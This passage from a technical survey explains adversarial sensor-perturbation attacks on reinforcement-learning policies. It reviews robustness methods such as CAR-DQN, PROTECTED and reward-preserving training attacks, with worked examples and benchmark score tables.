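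They argue in defence that the exceptions are few, with around ε^d of states affected when there are d state variables. That estimate is too optimistic when the best action changes along a line or surface. If a straight line divides a square of side 1 into two regions with different best actions, the vulnerable strip has an area of about 2ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 2 percent of the square, while ε² is 0.01 percent. The plant may also spend most of its time in the strip. For a cart-pole policy that can only push left or right, the two actions are equally good when the pole is upright and still, and a good policy keeps the pole close to that position.

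A weaker condition gives a more useful result. Near a switching point the two actions are almost equally good, so confusing them once costs little. Suppose that the true value of each action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. A false reading then shifts each value by at most Lε, and the action that looks best can be at most 2Lε worse than the one that is best. Over all future steps, the loss is at most

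2Lε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Lε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is 200Lε. The ordinary optimum is therefore nearly robust if values change slowly with the state, but it may be fragile where L is large, such as near a cliff edge.

Video games come closer to meeting the original assumption. At ε = 1/255, the attacker can change each pixel by at most one grey level. Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by far more than that, so no permitted attack can make one position of the ball look exactly like another. With a simple position sensor, an attack can do this, because a reading that is wrong by ε is the correct reading for some other position.

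*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves the assumption into the definition of the attacker, who may use only readings that leave the best action unchanged. The paper also extends the training method to PPO and to simulated robots with continuous actions, but the theory still requires a finite set of actions. The assumption is much harder to meet with continuous actions. In the scalar plant, for instance, the best correction is different at every state.

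### Why ordinary training misses the robust optimum

An ordinary DQN usually collapses under attack, even if the optimal policy for the game is robust and the DQN should come close to it. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Ordinary training reduces the average Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the network supplies the values. That average can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong in a few narrow regions.

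Suppose states range from 0 to 1 and an attacker can shift the sensor reading by up to 0.01. Fifty faulty intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart, cover only 0.05 percent of the states. A policy would hardly ever encounter one by chance, but an attacker can move the reading into one from any state. Limiting the policy's largest error (the infinity norm of the error) rules out such faults.

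The training method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error over all possible game images because computing it exactly is infeasible. For each recorded step, it searches for the reading within ε of the recorded one at which the network's value is furthest from the training target. It then gives more weight to the steps with the largest errors.

The table compares policies that share the same starting network. Each pair of scores gives the average without an attack, then the lower of the averages under two gradient-based attacks with ε = 1/255. The smoothness penalty appears in two versions, one using gradient search and one using network bounds.

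| Game | Ordinary DQN | Smoothness penalty, search | Smoothness penalty, bounds | CAR-DQN, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.6 / 21.1 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 / 0 | 1,249 / 966 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,307 / 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 | 33,380 / 20,482 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

CAR-DQN loses almost no score in ordinary play. The bound-based smoothness penalty lowers the ordinary score by 12 percent in Freeway and 6 percent in BankHeist. The robust policies scored higher in RoadRunner, but they had 4.5 million training steps on top of the starting network's six million, so this result does not show that robustness improves ordinary play.

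A further test casts some doubt on the explanation. Li and colleagues trained a version of CAR-DQN that still searched for the worst reading at each step but weighted all steps equally. In RoadRunner, it scored 40,890 without an attack and 36,740 under attack. Training on the average error at true readings gave scores of 43,795 and 0, so most of the robustness came from searching around each reading. Giving larger errors more weight raised the scores to 49,500 and 48,050, but training on only the largest error in each batch cut them to about 25,000.

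These tests did not use learned attacks, which have broken other policies that looked robust. A verifier also could not prove that any of the search-based CAR-DQN's actions would stay the same under attack. For a version trained with network bounds, it certified 95 to 99 percent of actions, depending on the game.

### Keeping several policies

A designer who cannot avoid the trade-off can train several policies and choose among them during operation. In the two-state example, one policy that matches its readings and one that does the opposite would together handle both attacks, provided the system can detect which attack is occurring.

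Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward of the best single policy in hindsight minus the reward actually earned. They first show that learning from scratch during operation can be practically impossible. In their example, one wrong action ruins the whole episode, the reward comes only at the end, and the attacker always reports the same meaningless reading. With two actions and 20 steps, the system would have to find the one correct sequence among about a million.

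Their defence, PROTECTED, therefore prepares a small set of policies in advance. Each round trains a new policy together with an attacker. The attacker searches for the attack under which the new policy beats every existing one by the widest margin, rather than for the most harmful attack. Training can stop when this margin becomes small. The aim is a set of non-dominated policies, meaning that for each policy, no random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack.

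During operation, the system draws one policy at the start of each episode and observes the total reward. It then raises that policy's weight according to the reward, with a larger correction for policies that it rarely tries. With K policies and T episodes, the average regret is at most

2√(K ln K / T)

as a fraction of the largest possible reward. For five policies, this is 20 percent after 800 episodes, and getting it down to 1 percent takes about 320,000. In practice the system found the best of five policies within 800 episodes. For a robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps at 50 steps per second, that is still four and a half hours.

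The table gives the average reward without an attack, then the lowest average under four kinds of attack, two of them learned.

| Task | ATLA | WocaR | PROTECTED, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,359 / 220 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

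PROTECTED does better in both conditions on all four robots, and three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the strongest attack. Training took about twice as long. However, the two numbers in its column may come from different policies in the set, so they do not show what a single policy can achieve. Each number is an average over 50 episodes. The system may need far more episodes than that to find the right policy, so the averages describe a defence that has already adapted. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary PPO policy, so it does not show how much performance is lost to robustness in normal operation.

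The method needs a trustworthy reward after each episode. If the system calculates the reward, such as distance travelled, from a sensor under attack, such as GPS, the attacker can make a failing policy look successful.

### When the attacker switches faster than the defence

This defence can still work against an attack that strikes at only a few steps. If the attacker follows the same rule in every episode, such as by falsifying one reading just before each corner, the system can learn which policy performs best. The defence has difficulty when the attacker's rule changes between episodes.

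Suppose an ordinary policy earns 100 per episode without an attack and 20 under attack, while a cautious one earns 80 and 70. The attack alternates between on and off in stretches of equal length. Always using the ordinary policy earns 60 on average, always using the cautious one earns 75, and switching at exactly the right moments would earn 85. A defence that always switches 100 episodes late earns 81.5 if each stretch lasts 1,000 episodes. With stretches of 350 episodes it earns 75, the same as the cautious policy alone. With stretches of 100 it uses the wrong policy every time and earns 50, less than either policy alone.

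The weighting rule in PROTECTED avoids that outcome because it counts rewards from all past episodes and chooses partly at random. Over many episodes, its average reward falls short of the best single policy's 75 by an amount that shrinks toward zero. This guarantee does not extend to the 85 that perfect switching would earn. The system also cannot change policy within an episode, so it may crash in the first attacked episode before it has learned anything.

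Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED on Ant against a strong learned attack that turned on and off, either periodically or at random. It earned a higher average reward than the earlier methods. But its policies also scored higher on Ant under constant conditions, so the result is weak evidence that the defence adapted to the switching.

### Limiting attacks during training

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, changes the attacks used to train a single policy. An attack of fixed size may be harmless on open ground but make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. The method therefore adjusts the attack's size at every step so that a good result remains possible.

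Let Q be the best achievable value of an action without an attack and Q_worst its best achievable value under the strongest attack. A training attack is allowed only if some policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the two values are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, a value of at least 68 must remain within reach.

The parameter α sets how much ordinary reward the policy should give up for safety. Suppose a risky route is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, while a safer route is worth 90 and 50. If the permitted attacks lower each route's value to its limit, α = 0.6 makes the risky route worth 68 and the safer one 74, so the policy learns to take the safer route. With α = 0.8 they are worth 84 and 82, so it learns to take the risky one. If the strongest attack reduces the reward on every route to zero, the routes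 always keep the ranking they have without an attack, and the policy learns to resist false readings but not to avoid risky places.

For a neural network, the program cannot calculate these values exactly, so it trains a second network to estimate the future reward of a slightly older copy of the policy after an attack of each size. At every step it tests 40 sizes and finds the largest that keeps the estimate above the limit. It then draws the attack size at random, with a 99 percent chance of staying below that maximum. Because the draw favours small sizes, the average attack is less than a quarter of the maximum. The program sets the direction of the error by using gradients to search for the action with the lowest estimated value.

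The experiments cover one task, HalfCheetah, with three random seeds. The researchers trained an ordinary SAC policy for 20 million steps, then continued for another 30 million under attack. Training with α = 0.6 gave the best balance, preserving ordinary performance better than training with attacks of a fixed or uniformly random size and earning more reward across a wide range of attack strengths. The paper plots rewards with and without attack but gives no numerical scores, so the loss of ordinary reward is hard to compare with the 45 percent that VALT-EPS lost on the same robot. The attack limits also differ, since this study bounds the combined size of the errors on all sensors, while the VALT tests bound each sensor separately. The evaluation did not include an attacker trained against the finished policy.
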